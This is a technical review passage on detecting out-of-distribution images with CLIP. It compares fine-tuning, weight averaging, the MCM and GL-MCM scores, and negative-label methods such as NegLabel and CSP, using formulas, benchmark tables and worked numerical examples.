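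Across ten tests, fine-tuning the whole model gave accuracy 2 percentage points higher than a linear probe, which trains only a final layer, on images like the training ones, but 7 points lower on images that differed from them. Training the final layer first and then the whole model beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on the others. The paper behind these figures uses "out-of-distribution" to mean known classes in an unfamiliar style or setting, so the figures measure classification accuracy, not detection of objects outside the list of classes.

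Current recipes for CLIP include some protection against this. Qu and Xie start with a final layer made from CLIP's text embeddings of the class names, which is already a good classifier. OpenCLIP's recipe for ViT-L/14 sets each layer's learning rate to 0.8 times that of the layer above it. Over 24 layers, this makes the lowest layers learn roughly 200 times more slowly than the top, so they stay close to their pre-trained state.

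Fine-tuning can still make detection worse. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found that some fine-tuned CLIP models classified better than zero-shot ones but detected OOD images worse. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports the same pattern. Models that went through an extra stage on ImageNet-12K, which has about 12,000 categories, did better than those tuned only on ImageNet's thousand classes, perhaps because the broader data preserved more of the model's general knowledge.

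OpenCLIP's recipe for that extra stage makes 60 passes through 12 million images, or 720 million images in total. By the same throughput estimate as before, this takes about 2,600 GPU-hours for a ViT-L/14. At the rate above, that is $3,600, more than ten times the cost of the ImageNet run that follows.

*Model Reprogramming Outperforms Fine-tuning on Out-of-distribution Data in Text-Image Encoders* (2024) reports worse results from fine-tuning. None of the tuned versions of CLIP it tested, with either ViT-B/32 or ViT-L/14, detected OOD images as well as the zero-shot model. However, it scored every model with MSP, the score that made the linear probe look worst in the 2022 comparison. It also leaves out full fine-tuning of ViT-L/14 for lack of computing power, so its result for that model covers only lighter forms of training.

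### The birds and the water

The clearest example of damage comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that places photos of birds on backgrounds of land or water. Water birds mostly appear on water and land birds on land, so a classifier can score well by using the background. Ming and colleagues tested detectors on land and water scenes without birds. A CLIP model trained on Waterbirds and scored with MSP accepted 39.57% of these scenes as birds, while zero-shot CLIP accepted 5.87%.

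The only training recipe the paper gives for CLIP is a linear layer on frozen features. If the Waterbirds model was trained this way, its image embeddings didn't change, and the trained layer had learned to rely on the background. The result is therefore probably not proof that fine-tuning ruins the encoder.

Another result in the same test supports this reading. A detector that used only the pre-trained image embeddings, measuring the distance to the nearest class average, accepted 2.21% of the empty scenes, so the embeddings held the information needed to tell a bird from a lake. The outcome is equally bad for the user, but a better score or more varied training photos might be enough to fix it without repairing the encoder.

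Training did less harm on the other tasks. With ten ImageNet classes as known and twenty similar classes as OOD (a dog against a wolf, for example), FPR95 was 9.38% for the trained model and 5.00% for zero-shot CLIP. With the roles swapped, the figures were 12.51% and 12.91%. On a dataset of food photos, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 86.3% to 92.5% and left AUROC almost unchanged, at 99.5% against 99.4%.

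### When a little training helps

Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, got more encouraging results with methods that change less of the model. They kept both encoders of a CLIP-B/16 frozen and gave each method 16 labelled images per class. Two of the methods, CoOp and CoCoOp, learn a few prompt vectors. Two others, TipAdaptor and TipAdaptorF, compare a new image with stored embeddings of the labelled ones, and TipAdaptorF also trains those embeddings. The known classes came from five datasets, and the OOD images from the four standard sets.

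The largest gains were on Caltech-101, a collection of about a hundred varied kinds of object:

| Method | FPR95, highest similarity | FPR95, MCM |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 37.96% | 15.28% |
| TipAdaptor | 13.86% | 6.19% |
| TipAdaptorF | 14.78% | 6.07% |
| CoOp | 8.35% | 6.41% |
| CoCoOp | 5.94% | 5.02% |

Zero-shot CLIP already had an FPR95 of about 3% or less on cars, pets and food, so there was little left to gain. On ImageNet-1k, CoOp with MCM reached 37.74%, slightly better than the much larger zero-shot CLIP-L (38.17%). CoOp also raised the accuracy of CLIP-B/16 from 68.8% to 71.6%.

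Ming and Li measured the angle between each image embedding and the nearest class prototype. After prompt learning, known-class images were closer to their prototypes and OOD images were farther away, which helps to explain the improvement, although the angles changed by only a few degrees.

Results here also depended on the score. In tuned models, plain MSP at the temperature CLIP uses for classification did not separate known and OOD images well, though other scores did. Ming and Li also trained a linear probe on the 16 images per class of Caltech-101. Its best result was 14.04%, barely better than zero-shot CLIP with MCM and much worse than prompt learning. They attributed this to overfitting on so few examples.

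This study shows that labelled images can improve detection without changing the encoder, which removes one of the main reasons to risk fine-tuning it. Because the encoders stayed fixed, the study can't show that fine-tuning them is safe.

The case for deeper training is strongest where CLIP's pre-training is weak. *COOkeD* (2025) compares zero-shot CLIP, a linear probe on CLIP and an ordinary classifier trained end to end. The two CLIP versions are generally better at detecting far-OOD images, but the ordinary classifier can do well on near-OOD ones. On texture photos, which CLIP handles poorly, a small ResNet-18 trained on the task was far better than zero-shot CLIP at near-OOD detection.

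### Mixing the old and new weights

A simple trick recovers much of what fine-tuning loses. Since the original and the tuned model have the same structure, the user can average them, weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

*Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) describes WiSE-FT, which mixes the weights of the original CLIP and the fine-tuned model without further training. A coefficient α sets the mix, from 0 for the original CLIP to 1 for the fine-tuned model. WiSE-FT improved accuracy on changed versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and it gained 1.6 points on ImageNet itself.

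Model patching uses the same formula to add new skills without losing old ones. Cherti and colleagues tuned OpenCLIP models on eight tasks at once, including car models, satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They then tried α in steps of 0.1 and chose the value with the best average on the eight tasks, as long as accuracy on ImageNet fell by no more than one point.

| Model | Original | Tuned | Mixed | ImageNet, original to mixed |
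|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI's weights) | 55.3% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 68.3% to 67.7% |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenCLIP's weights) | 64.7% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 75.3% to 74.5% |

The mixed ViT-L/14 keeps almost all of the gain and loses less than a point on ImageNet. The smaller model loses slightly more. These results only measure classification, though, and a model that keeps its ImageNet accuracy may still have become worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Anyone fine-tuning a model for OOD detection should therefore also test detection when choosing α, which takes a set of OOD images and a few extra evaluations but no new training.

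### What each new task costs

Computing is the smallest recurring cost. Fine-tuning at ImageNet scale uses 1.28 million labelled images. At 16 images per class, a factory that checks for forty defects would need only 640, but someone who knows the defects has to label the images, and rare defects may not have 16 examples.

Each task also gets its own model. The extra computation matters more than the storage, since a ViT-L/14 image encoder takes up only about 1.2 GB. A system with one shared encoder computes an image's embedding once and can compare it with any number of class lists, whereas ten tuned encoders must each process the image, using about 81 billion multiplications apiece. Patching reduces this computation because a single mixed model can serve several tasks.

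The user also has to validate the model again after every training run. Training changes the similarities between images and class names, so the old threshold no longer accepts 95% of known-class images. The user has to set a new one with labelled images held out of training, because a tuned model is usually more confident about images it has already seen. If the factory later adds a forty-first defect class, the user has to label, train and test again.

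Customers of a closed model can't fine-tune it unless the provider offers fine-tuning, but they can still train a small classifier on its embeddings.

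## Scoring an image against the names of the known classes

Maximum concept matching (MCM) is the simplest out-of-distribution detector for CLIP. It scores an image using only the names of the known classes, and Ming and colleagues compared it with trained detectors. Newer methods perform better, but several of them extend MCM's formula and share its weaknesses.

### The procedure

MCM starts like ordinary zero-shot classification, with the cosine similarity s_k between the image and each of the K class names. It applies a softmax with temperature τ to these similarities, keeps the largest result as the OOD score and compares it with the threshold λ:

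$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_{k}\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The calculation is the same as in ordinary CLIP classification, except that Ming and colleagues set the temperature to 1 instead of 0.01. With K names, the lowest possible score is 1/K, which an image gets when it is equally similar to every name.

### Three classes, two temperatures

Suppose the list is again owl, sparrow and heron. In this invented example, a photo of an owl has similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.21 with the three names, and a photo of a lorry has 0.24, 0.23 and 0.23. At temperature 1, the owl photo's score is 1.350 / (1.350 + 1.246 + 1.234), or 0.352.

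| Photo | Similarities | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 0.30, 0.22, 0.21 | 0.352 | 0.9995 |
| Lorry | 0.24, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.336 | 0.576 |

Detection only requires the scores to be in the right order. At temperature 1, both scores are close to the minimum of 0.333, but a threshold of 0.34 still separates these two photos. FPR95 and AUROC also depend only on the order of the scores.

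An approximation makes it clearer what MCM measures. When τ is large compared with the differences between the similarities, e^x is close to 1 + x, and the score becomes

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)\approx\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{s_{\max}-\bar{s}}{\tau}\right)$$

where s̄ is the image's average similarity over all the names. So at temperature 1, MCM measures how far the best name stands above the average name, which is 0.057 for the owl and 0.007 for the lorry. A higher temperature squeezes the scores together but hardly changes their order. This explains why Ming and colleagues got similar results with any temperature from 0.5 to 100.

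At a temperature of 0.01, a name whose similarity is 0.05 below the best one adds less than 1% to the softmax sum, so the score depends almost entirely on the closest competitors. An unrelated photo can therefore score higher than a photo of a known class when the list has look-alikes. If the list is crow, raven and heron, a crow photo might have similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.21, and an unrelated photo 0.24, 0.22 and 0.22. The crow photo then scores 0.73 and the unrelated photo 0.79. At temperature 1, the crow photo scores higher, by 0.344 to 0.338.

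ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog among its classes, so an image of a known class often has nearly equal similarities to two class names. When Ming and colleagues used only the difference between the two highest similarities as a score, FPR95 on ImageNet-1k was 89.19%, close to the 95% that random scoring would give.

### Does the temperature need tuning?

The right temperature depends on the dataset, according to Ming and Li and to *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), which uses MCM as its standard score. Tuning the temperature would require OOD images, which users of a names-only method usually don't have.

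The available tests suggest that the temperature needs little tuning once it is high enough. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, varied it from 0.001 to 2 for five CLIP encoders. Results improved up to about 0.1 and then levelled off. Their score differs from plain MCM because its denominator also includes generic prompts such as "an unrelated object", but the approximation above predicts the same behaviour for MCM. A temperature of 1 is a safe default.

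The scores fall just above 1/K, where K is the number of known classes, so they need more decimal places than are usually given for probabilities. In one test with 60 known classes, the threshold was 0.0178 and the minimum possible score was 0.0167. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.001, so a threshold set for one list of classes doesn't work for a list of a different length.

### Why the softmax helps here and hurts elsewhere

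Adding the same amount to all of an image's similarities leaves the softmax unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. If the lorry's similarities were all 0.06 higher, its best match would tie with the owl's at 0.30, but its MCM score would still be 0.336. The softmax therefore keeps only the differences between similarities, which is a drawback if their overall level carries useful information.

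In a conventional classifier, training with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, raises the output for the correct class and lowers all the others. The winning output for a known image is then already far above the rest. Ming and colleagues argue that applying a softmax to these outputs exaggerates the model's confidence, even for OOD images, and so makes known and OOD images harder to tell apart. This fits the earlier linear-probe results on CLIP-L, where the energy score, which keeps the overall level of the outputs, beat MSP by 24 points.

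CLIP is trained to match images with whole captions, and as a result an image's similarities to a list of class names are close together. An OOD image is about equally similar to all of the names. The useful signal is the small gap between the highest similarity and the rest, and the softmax separates this gap from the overall level of similarity, which varies from photo to photo.

So the ranking of the scores reverses when there is no trained layer. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, MCM's FPR95 of 43.93% is about half the energy score's. Ming and colleagues report 42.74% for MCM, the figure used below. In their tests, two other measures of how uneven the similarities are did badly, with an FPR95 of 78.11% for the variance of the similarities and 92.37% for the entropy of the softmax output.

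### The theorem and its numerical check

Ming and colleagues also offer a proof that the softmax reduces false positives. They compare MCM, with threshold λ, to a detector that uses the highest similarity directly, with threshold λ_wo ("without softmax").

The proof rests on one assumption about OOD images. Call the highest and second-highest similarities s₍₁₎ and s₍₂₎. There must be a number δ such that, for every OOD image, the other similarities lie on average less than δ below the second-highest:

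$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq(1)}\left(s_{(2)}-s_i\right)<\delta$$

In words, once the best match is set aside, the rest are nearly equal. The theorem then says that MCM's false positive rate is no higher than that of the raw similarity for any temperature above

$$T=\frac{\lambda\,(K-1)\,(\lambda_{\text{wo}}+\delta-s_{(2)})}{K\lambda-1}$$

The argument takes three steps:

- MCM accepts an image when its score exceeds λ, which means that the sum of e^((s_i − s₍₁₎)/τ) over all classes is below 1/λ. Since e^x is never less than 1 + x, the sum of the gaps s₍₁₎ − s_i must then exceed (K − 1/λ)τ.
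- The assumption limits that sum of gaps to (K − 1)(s₍₁₎ − s₍₂₎ + δ). Together, the two inequalities force s₍₁₎ to be above s₍₂₎ − δ + (K − 1/λ)τ/(K − 1).
- When τ is greater than T, this lower limit is greater than λ_wo. Every OOD image that MCM accepts would therefore also pass the test without the softmax.

To show that the condition holds in practice, Ming and colleagues used ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes, with iNaturalist as the OOD set. From their plots they estimated λ_wo = 0.26, δ = 0.03, s₍₂₎ = 0.23 and λ = 0.011, which give T ≈ 0.65. They conclude that a temperature of 1 is provably better than no softmax.

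That conclusion depends on how λ was rounded. The denominator Kλ − 1 is 0.1 when λ is 0.011 but only 0.05 when λ is 0.0105, which doubles the bound to about 1.25, so a temperature of 1 no longer satisfies it. The break-even value of λ is about 0.0106, and a reading from a plot to the nearest thousandth is too coarse to show whether λ is above or below that.

The second-highest similarity also varies between images, but the check uses the same value for all of them. For an OOD image with s₍₂₎ = 0.19 and everything else the same, T is 1.09.

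A higher temperature does not help either. The threshold λ has to accept 95% of known-class images, so as the temperature rises, λ moves towards 1/K and T grows almost in proportion to the temperature. In effect, the condition requires known images at the threshold to have a best match at least 0.06 above their average similarity. This margin is 0.1 with λ = 0.011 and 0.05 with λ = 0.0105.

The bound is a sufficient condition, so failing to meet it would not mean the softmax performs worse. The measured result is better evidence for the softmax, which lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points on the same pair of datasets.

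### How much the list matters

Ming and colleagues tested MCM with CLIP-B/16 on eight lists of known classes, using the four standard OOD sets each time. For six of the lists, they also tested the highest similarity without a softmax as the score.

| Known classes | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 0.33% | 2.22% |
| ImageNet-20 | 2.60% | 13.93% |
| ImageNet-100 | 32.58% | not tested |
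| ImageNet-1k | 42.74% | 69.08% |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Dishes (Food-101) | 1.86% | 2.37% |
| Cat and dog breeds (Oxford Pets) | 1.70% | 0.14% |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 7.09% | not tested |

With ten ImageNet classes, the detector makes almost no mistakes, but with a thousand it accepts more than 40% of OOD images. A long, varied list of classes gives an unrelated image more chances to resemble one of them. Length alone doesn't explain the results, because FPR95 is 1.86% on Food-101 and 32.58% on ImageNet-100, which has almost the same number of classes. Every class in Food-101 is food, while the OOD sets contain plants, scenes and textures.

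Softmax usually helps, but the pets are an exception. Any photo of a dog is fairly similar to the names of all dog breeds, so subtracting the average removes the evidence that the photo shows a dog. For example, a beagle might have similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.28 with the names of three hounds, while a lorry might have 0.20, 0.17 and 0.17. MCM gives the beagle 0.338 and the lorry 0.340, so it ranks them in the wrong order, whereas the highest similarity separates them easily.

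Ming and Li likewise found that the highest similarity works well on lists of closely related classes after fine-tuning. This score has no temperature to set and is a reasonable choice when the classes are all of one kind. With a single class, it is the only usable score of the two, because MCM gives every image a score of 1.

### Better wording and larger models

Averaging the embeddings of several templates, which makes CLIP's classification more accurate, also improves MCM. Ming and colleagues used five templates. One was the plain "a photo of a {label}", and the other four described the photo as blurry, as showing many of the objects, or as showing a large or a small one. With CLIP-L on ImageNet-1k, this lowered FPR95 from 38.17% to 35.23%, slightly lower than with the 80 templates from the original CLIP paper.

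Rewording the class prompts can also make detection worse. When Lee and colleagues rephrased them, detection tended to get worse the further the new text embeddings were from the originals, with a correlation of about −0.42 between distance and change in AUROC. Blur and most kinds of image noise had much less effect. Their score includes the extra prompts mentioned above, but MCM depends on the same class embeddings, so anyone who edits a template should test the detector again.

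A larger encoder also helps. Moving from CLIP-B to CLIP-L lowered MCM's FPR95 from 42.74% to 38.17% and raised classification accuracy from 67.01% to 73.28%. The improvement in FPR95 came entirely from the plant and scene images. On Textures, FPR95 rose slightly, from 57.77% to 59.88%. A ResNet version of CLIP with more parameters than CLIP-B had a higher FPR95 than CLIP-B, at 45.27%, so size isn't the only factor.

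### Scoring the patches as well

MCM compares the names with a single embedding of the whole image. A ViT-B/16 computes a feature for each of 14 × 14 patches, and its last layer blends them into that one embedding. The blending does not depend on which objects are on the user's list. If a known object takes up a small part of a busy photo, its contribution may be too weak for MCM to detect.

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, address this by adding a second score. They skip the blending step and project each patch's feature into the space that CLIP's text embeddings occupy, so every patch i has its own similarity s_{i,k} with every class name k. The final score, global-local maximum concept matching, is

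$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}}(x)=S_{\text{MCM}}(x)+w\cdot\max_{i,k}\frac{e^{s_{i,k}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_{i,j}/\tau}}$$

One patch that clearly matches one name is enough to raise the score. The weight w is 0.5 for ImageNet, where most photos have one main object, and 1 for photos of several objects. On ImageNet-1k with CLIP-B/16, the FPR95 values are:

| OOD set | MCM | Patch score alone | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
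| iNaturalist | 30.91% | 49.19% | 17.42% |
| SUN | 37.59% | 73.65% | 30.75% |
| Places | 44.69% | 79.14% | 37.62% |
| Textures | 57.77% | 92.39% | 55.20% |
| Average | 42.74% | 73.59% | 35.25% |

Hu and colleagues list an almost identical average of 35.06%. The patch score is poor by itself, because a single patch shows too little of a large object, but it corrects some of MCM's errors. For example, MCM rejected a photo with a small cradle in it, and the patch score rejected a photo of a bird that filled the frame, but the combined score accepted both.

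Temperature also affects GL-MCM, whose average rises to 50.72%, worse than plain MCM's, when the patch score uses the classification temperature of 0.01.

GL-MCM also helps with photos that show a known object next to an unlisted one. In a test of such photos built from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it lowered the average FPR95 from 73.96% to 62.21%, so the detector still missed most OOD images.

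Users must decide whether to accept a photo that shows both a listed class and an unlisted object. Most of ImageNet's photos of stretchers also show people, and rejecting those would make the class useless. But GL-MCM makes it harder for a system to catch every unlisted object, because one matching patch can outweigh everything else in the picture. A smaller w reduces this effect. Miyai and colleagues support their values of w with results on the same benchmarks, and a user with no OOD images can't repeat that comparison.

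GL-MCM needs access to the patch features, so it doesn't work with services that return only the final embedding. In a timing test on COCO, it took 31.53 milliseconds per image, compared with 19.39 for MCM and 87.35 for Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects from text descriptions. Memory use hardly changed.

All the scores in this section need the same small preparation:

| Score | Inputs | Access to the model | Set-up | Added cost per image | FPR95 on ImageNet-1k |
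|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Class names | Embeddings | Seconds, to embed the names | Almost none | 42.74% |
| Highest similarity | Class names | Embeddings | Seconds | None | 69.08% |
| Energy | Class names | Embeddings | Seconds | Almost none | 82.21% |
| GL-MCM | Class names and a weight w | Patch features | Seconds | About 12 milliseconds | 35.25% |

The first three cost so little because CLIP has already computed the similarities in order to classify the image.

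### Where names are not enough

Images that resemble one known class are the hardest to detect. A bat might have similarities of 0.27, 0.19 and 0.18 with owl, sparrow and heron. Each is 0.03 lower than the owl photo's, so the bat gets the same MCM score, 0.352. MCM only measures whether one name fits better than the others on the list, and "owl" fits a bat better than "heron" does. On a harder test with OOD images close to ImageNet's classes, MCM's FPR95 is 79.02%. Adding "bat" to the denominator would solve this case, and the methods in the next section build on that idea.

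Textures is the hardest of the four standard OOD sets for both MCM and GL-MCM. Lee and colleagues plotted image embeddings in two dimensions and found that the Textures images, unlike those from the other OOD sets, lay close to the ImageNet images. Some of this overlap may be genuine, because ImageNet has classes for honeycombs and spider webs, and Textures has categories for honeycombed and cobwebbed surfaces. A few of the "errors" are therefore arguably correct answers.

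There may also be a limit to how well text can represent a class. Hu and colleagues argue that the embedding of a class name is a poor prototype, the single vector that stands for the class. They prove that the best prototype for separating a set of labelled images is a weighted combination of the image embeddings. Any part of a text embedding that lies outside the space spanned by those image embeddings therefore adds to its distance from the best prototype, and rewording the text cannot close the gap completely unless it removes that part.

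The proven minimum distance falls to zero once the image embeddings span the whole space. CLIP-B/16's embeddings have 512 dimensions, so this takes only 512 linearly independent ones, and ImageNet's training set almost certainly contains that many.

The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. Hu and colleagues started from the same class names and shifted the prototypes towards the unlabelled images that arrived during the test. This lowered FPR95 from 43.93% to 30.48%, a better result than GL-MCM's, without using patch features. However, the detector then depends on which images it receives.

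## Adding labels for what the image might be instead

MCM compares an image only with the names on the user's list, so the bat photo, with a similarity of 0.27 to "owl", could be accepted as an owl. If the detector also had the word "bat", with a similarity of 0.30, that word would get 95% of the softmax probability at CLIP's temperature of 0.01, and the detector could reject the photo. Researchers call such a word a negative label. Choosing these words is difficult because users rarely know what the unfamiliar images will show.

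### Supplied names and generated names

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan tried the simplest version in the 2021 paper where they also fine-tuned Vision Transformers. They assumed the user knows the names of the OOD classes, and gave CLIP those names along with the known ones. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested this on the standard benchmark in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), using the real class names of the four OOD sets. FPR95 was 64.20% at a temperature of 1 and 14.69% at 0.01, compared with 42.74% for MCM. Users don't have these names in practice, so the 14.69% is mainly useful as a rough target for methods that have to guess them.

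ZOC (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a captioning model trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, to write candidate labels for each incoming image. CLIP then compares the image with these candidates and with the known classes. This works poorly when there are many known classes. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt ZOC for ImageNet-1k with LLaVA, a newer model that describes images in text, and still measured an FPR95 of 85.19%, not far from the 95% that random scoring would give.

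While building their method, Jiang and colleagues found that LLaVA often describes a photo of an Alaskan malamute as "dog". ImageNet lists breeds, so "dog" matches no class name and becomes a candidate OOD label. It then counts as evidence that the photo is out-of-distribution, even though the breed is a known class. They had ChatGPT remove words similar to ImageNet's class names, and the 85.19% result includes that step.

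Generating names also takes a lot of computation, because the captioner must run on every image. A language model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 7 billion multiplications for each word or image patch it processes, so processing a few hundred patches takes more computation than a hundred passes through CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder.

### NegLabel: ten thousand words from a dictionary

NegLabel, Jiang and colleagues' own method, uses one fixed list of words for all images. The candidates are the nouns and adjectives of WordNet, a large database of English words. The mining step keeps the words that are least similar to the known classes:

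1. Embed the K class names and all the candidate words with CLIP's text encoder.
2. For each candidate w, compute its distance to every class name, defined as the negative of the cosine similarity.
3. Take the 5th percentile of these distances as the candidate's distance to the whole list.
4. Keep the 10,000 candidates with the largest distance, about 15% of the total.

With t_k for the embedding of class name k, the third step is

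$$d(w)=\operatorname{percentile}_{5}\{-w\cdot t_k : k=1,\dots,K\}$$

For ImageNet-1k, the 5th percentile is the distance to roughly the 50th closest class name. Using the closest name instead would let a single unusual class name determine whether a word stays. However, FPR95 was only slightly higher with the closest name (26.81%) than with the 5th percentile (25.40%).

The OOD score is the share of the softmax that falls on the known classes. With s_k for the image's similarity to class k and n_j for its similarity to negative label j, it is

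$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

M is the number of negative labels, and τ is 0.01. In the example with three known classes, suppose the best negative label has a similarity of 0.25 with the owl photo and 0.29 with the lorry photo, and the other negative labels have similarities too low to matter.

| Photo | Similarities with owl, sparrow, heron | Best negative label | MCM at τ = 0.01 | NegLabel |
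|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 0.30, 0.22, 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.9995 | 0.993 |
| Lorry | 0.24, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.576 | 0.012 |

The owl's score hardly changes, while the lorry's drops almost to zero.

A low temperature suits NegLabel's score, although it hurt MCM on lists with look-alikes such as crow and raven. NegLabel adds up the probabilities of all the known classes, so how the total is split among them doesn't matter. For example, CLIP classifies an ImageNet photo of a husky in a shark costume as a great white shark. The image still counts as known despite the wrong classification, because shark and husky are both on the list.

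At a temperature of 1, all 10,000 words would count almost equally, so one good match would barely affect the sum. Jiang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 52.85% at that setting. Their results for other temperatures are a poor guide to tuning the temperature precisely, because the table probably contains errors. FPR95 goes from 27.59% at 0.016 to 58.93% at 0.025 and back down to 27.05% at 0.032, but the score changes too smoothly with temperature for such a jump to be plausible.

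The wording of the prompt matters more than it did for MCM. "The nice {label}." gave 25.40%, the bare label 28.34% and "A photo of a {label}." 36.78%.

### Splitting the words into groups

With 10,000 words, some will match a photo of a known class by accident. NegLabel reduces the effect of these matches by dividing the words into 100 groups of 100. It computes a score for each group together with all the known classes, then averages the 100 scores.

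Suppose one stray word has a similarity of 0.31 with the owl photo. Without groups, the owl's score falls to about 0.27. With groups, only one of the 100 scores falls, and if the most similar negative label in every other group has a similarity of 0.25, the average score is 0.986.

The same averaging also makes OOD images that match only one word harder to detect, because it raises their scores. If "lorry" is the only word at 0.29 and the best match in each of the other 99 groups is at 0.25, the lorry's score rises from 0.012 to 0.39. That is still far below the owl's score, but the method relies on OOD images being somewhat similar to many words. Grouping helped overall on ImageNet-1k, lowering FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%. The number of groups made little difference between 50 and 1,000.

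### How many words to keep

Jiang and colleagues compared mined words with words drawn at random from WordNet:

| Number of negative labels | FPR95, mined words | FPR95, random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.24% | 45.00% |
| 1,000 | 36.14% | 35.69% |
| 10,000 | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 50,000 | 31.67% | 34.03% |

The 100 words farthest from ImageNet's classes don't help, probably because they are far from every photo, whether or not it shows a known class. Choosing the farthest words helps when the list has around 10,000 of them. Longer lists start to include words that resemble the known classes.

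Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of many words with a simple model. Each negative label either matches an image or doesn't. A known-class image matches any given label with probability p₁ and an OOD image with a higher probability p₂. If the matches are independent and the detector just counts them, the normal approximation to the binomial distribution gives

$$\text{FPR95}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma_1-\sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sigma_2}\right),\qquad \sigma_i^2=p_i(1-p_i)$$

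Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and 1.645 is the value of z for which it is 95%. Since p₁ is smaller than p₂, FPR95 falls as M grows. With p₁ = 1% and p₂ = 2%, for example, it is 14% for 1,000 labels and about one in a billion for 10,000. Real detectors make far more errors than that, so the model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Labels are not independent, because a photo that matches "boat" will also match "ship", and p₁ and p₂ change as the list grows.

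Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, added this second effect. The mining step takes the most distant words first, so p₁ starts low and rises with every word added, until it equals p₂ when the list includes the whole dictionary. The error therefore falls and then rises again, as in the table. If p₁ rises in a straight line from p₀, the lowest error, measured at a threshold that accepts half of the known-class images, is

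$$\text{FPR50}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{2\sqrt{N}\;r^{3/2}\,(p_2-p_0)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)-v}}\right)$$

Here N is the number of candidate words, r is the best share to keep, and v is the variance of the match probability across words. A better word list therefore needs more candidates that are likely to match OOD images and don't just repeat one another.

A bigger dictionary usually fails to meet the last two conditions. It includes rare words such as "metaphysics", which match no photo, and synonyms such as "cellphone" for "smartphone", which add nothing new. Chen and colleagues found no consistent gain from larger dictionaries.

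### What it costs

NegLabel adds about 2MD operations (multiplications and additions) per image, where M is the number of labels and D is the number of values in each embedding. With 10,000 labels and 512 values, that is about 10 million operations, or 0.03% of the roughly 35 billion in a ViT-B/16 image pass. The stored embeddings take up 20 MB.

Jiang and colleagues put the extra running time at less than 1% of the network's own and at about 1 millisecond per image. These figures agree only if CLIP takes more than 100 milliseconds per image. Miyai and colleagues measured 19 milliseconds for MCM, and 1 millisecond would add about 5% to that, which is still small.

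Mining the extra labels takes a few minutes on one RTX 3090 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The word embeddings do not depend on the class list, so a user who stores them can switch to a new list much faster. Comparing 70,000 words with 1,000 class names takes about as many operations as encoding two images. The method needs only embeddings, so customers of a closed embedding service can use it too.

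### Better words: CSP and debiased mining

Chen and colleagues' method, CSP (conjugated semantic pool), creates new labels instead of searching for more words. It joins adjectives from WordNet to one of 14 general nouns, such as "creature", "item", "place" and "pattern", to make labels like "white creature" and "communal place". One such label can match photos from many categories, including ones whose names are not in the dictionary. CSP adds these phrases to the ordinary words and then uses NegLabel's mining, score and groups unchanged.

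Average FPR95 on the four standard sets fell from 25.40% to 17.51%. Most of the gain comes from Textures, where the ordinary words alone gave 57.62% and adding the phrases lowered this to 25.78%. The phrases probably help there because a close-up of a surface often shows no object with a name, but a phrase like "striped pattern" can describe it. The list of general nouns also includes "landscape", "scene" and "vista", which suit the two scene collections in the test. Chen and colleagues report that many other choices of nouns also improve on NegLabel. The phrases help less when the OOD images all look alike. On the plant images of iNaturalist, adding them raised FPR95 slightly, from 1.40% to 1.54%.

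Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, address a different problem. Distance between embeddings is an imperfect guide to meaning, so some mined words still describe known classes. Their solution starts by treating the dictionary as a mixture. A share π of its words fit the known classes and the rest don't. The average over true negative labels then follows from two averages that a user can estimate:

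$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}\big[e^{n/\tau}\big]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{dictionary}}\big[e^{n/\tau}\big]-\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}\big[e^{n/\tau}\big]}{1-\pi}$$

Peng and colleagues compute the first average using 12,000 WordNet words from the regions where the embeddings are most densely packed. They compute the second using the embeddings of the known class names with a little random noise added. They set π to 0.5. Their FPR95 of 22.37% is better than NegLabel's but not CSP's, and their main comparison leaves out CSP.

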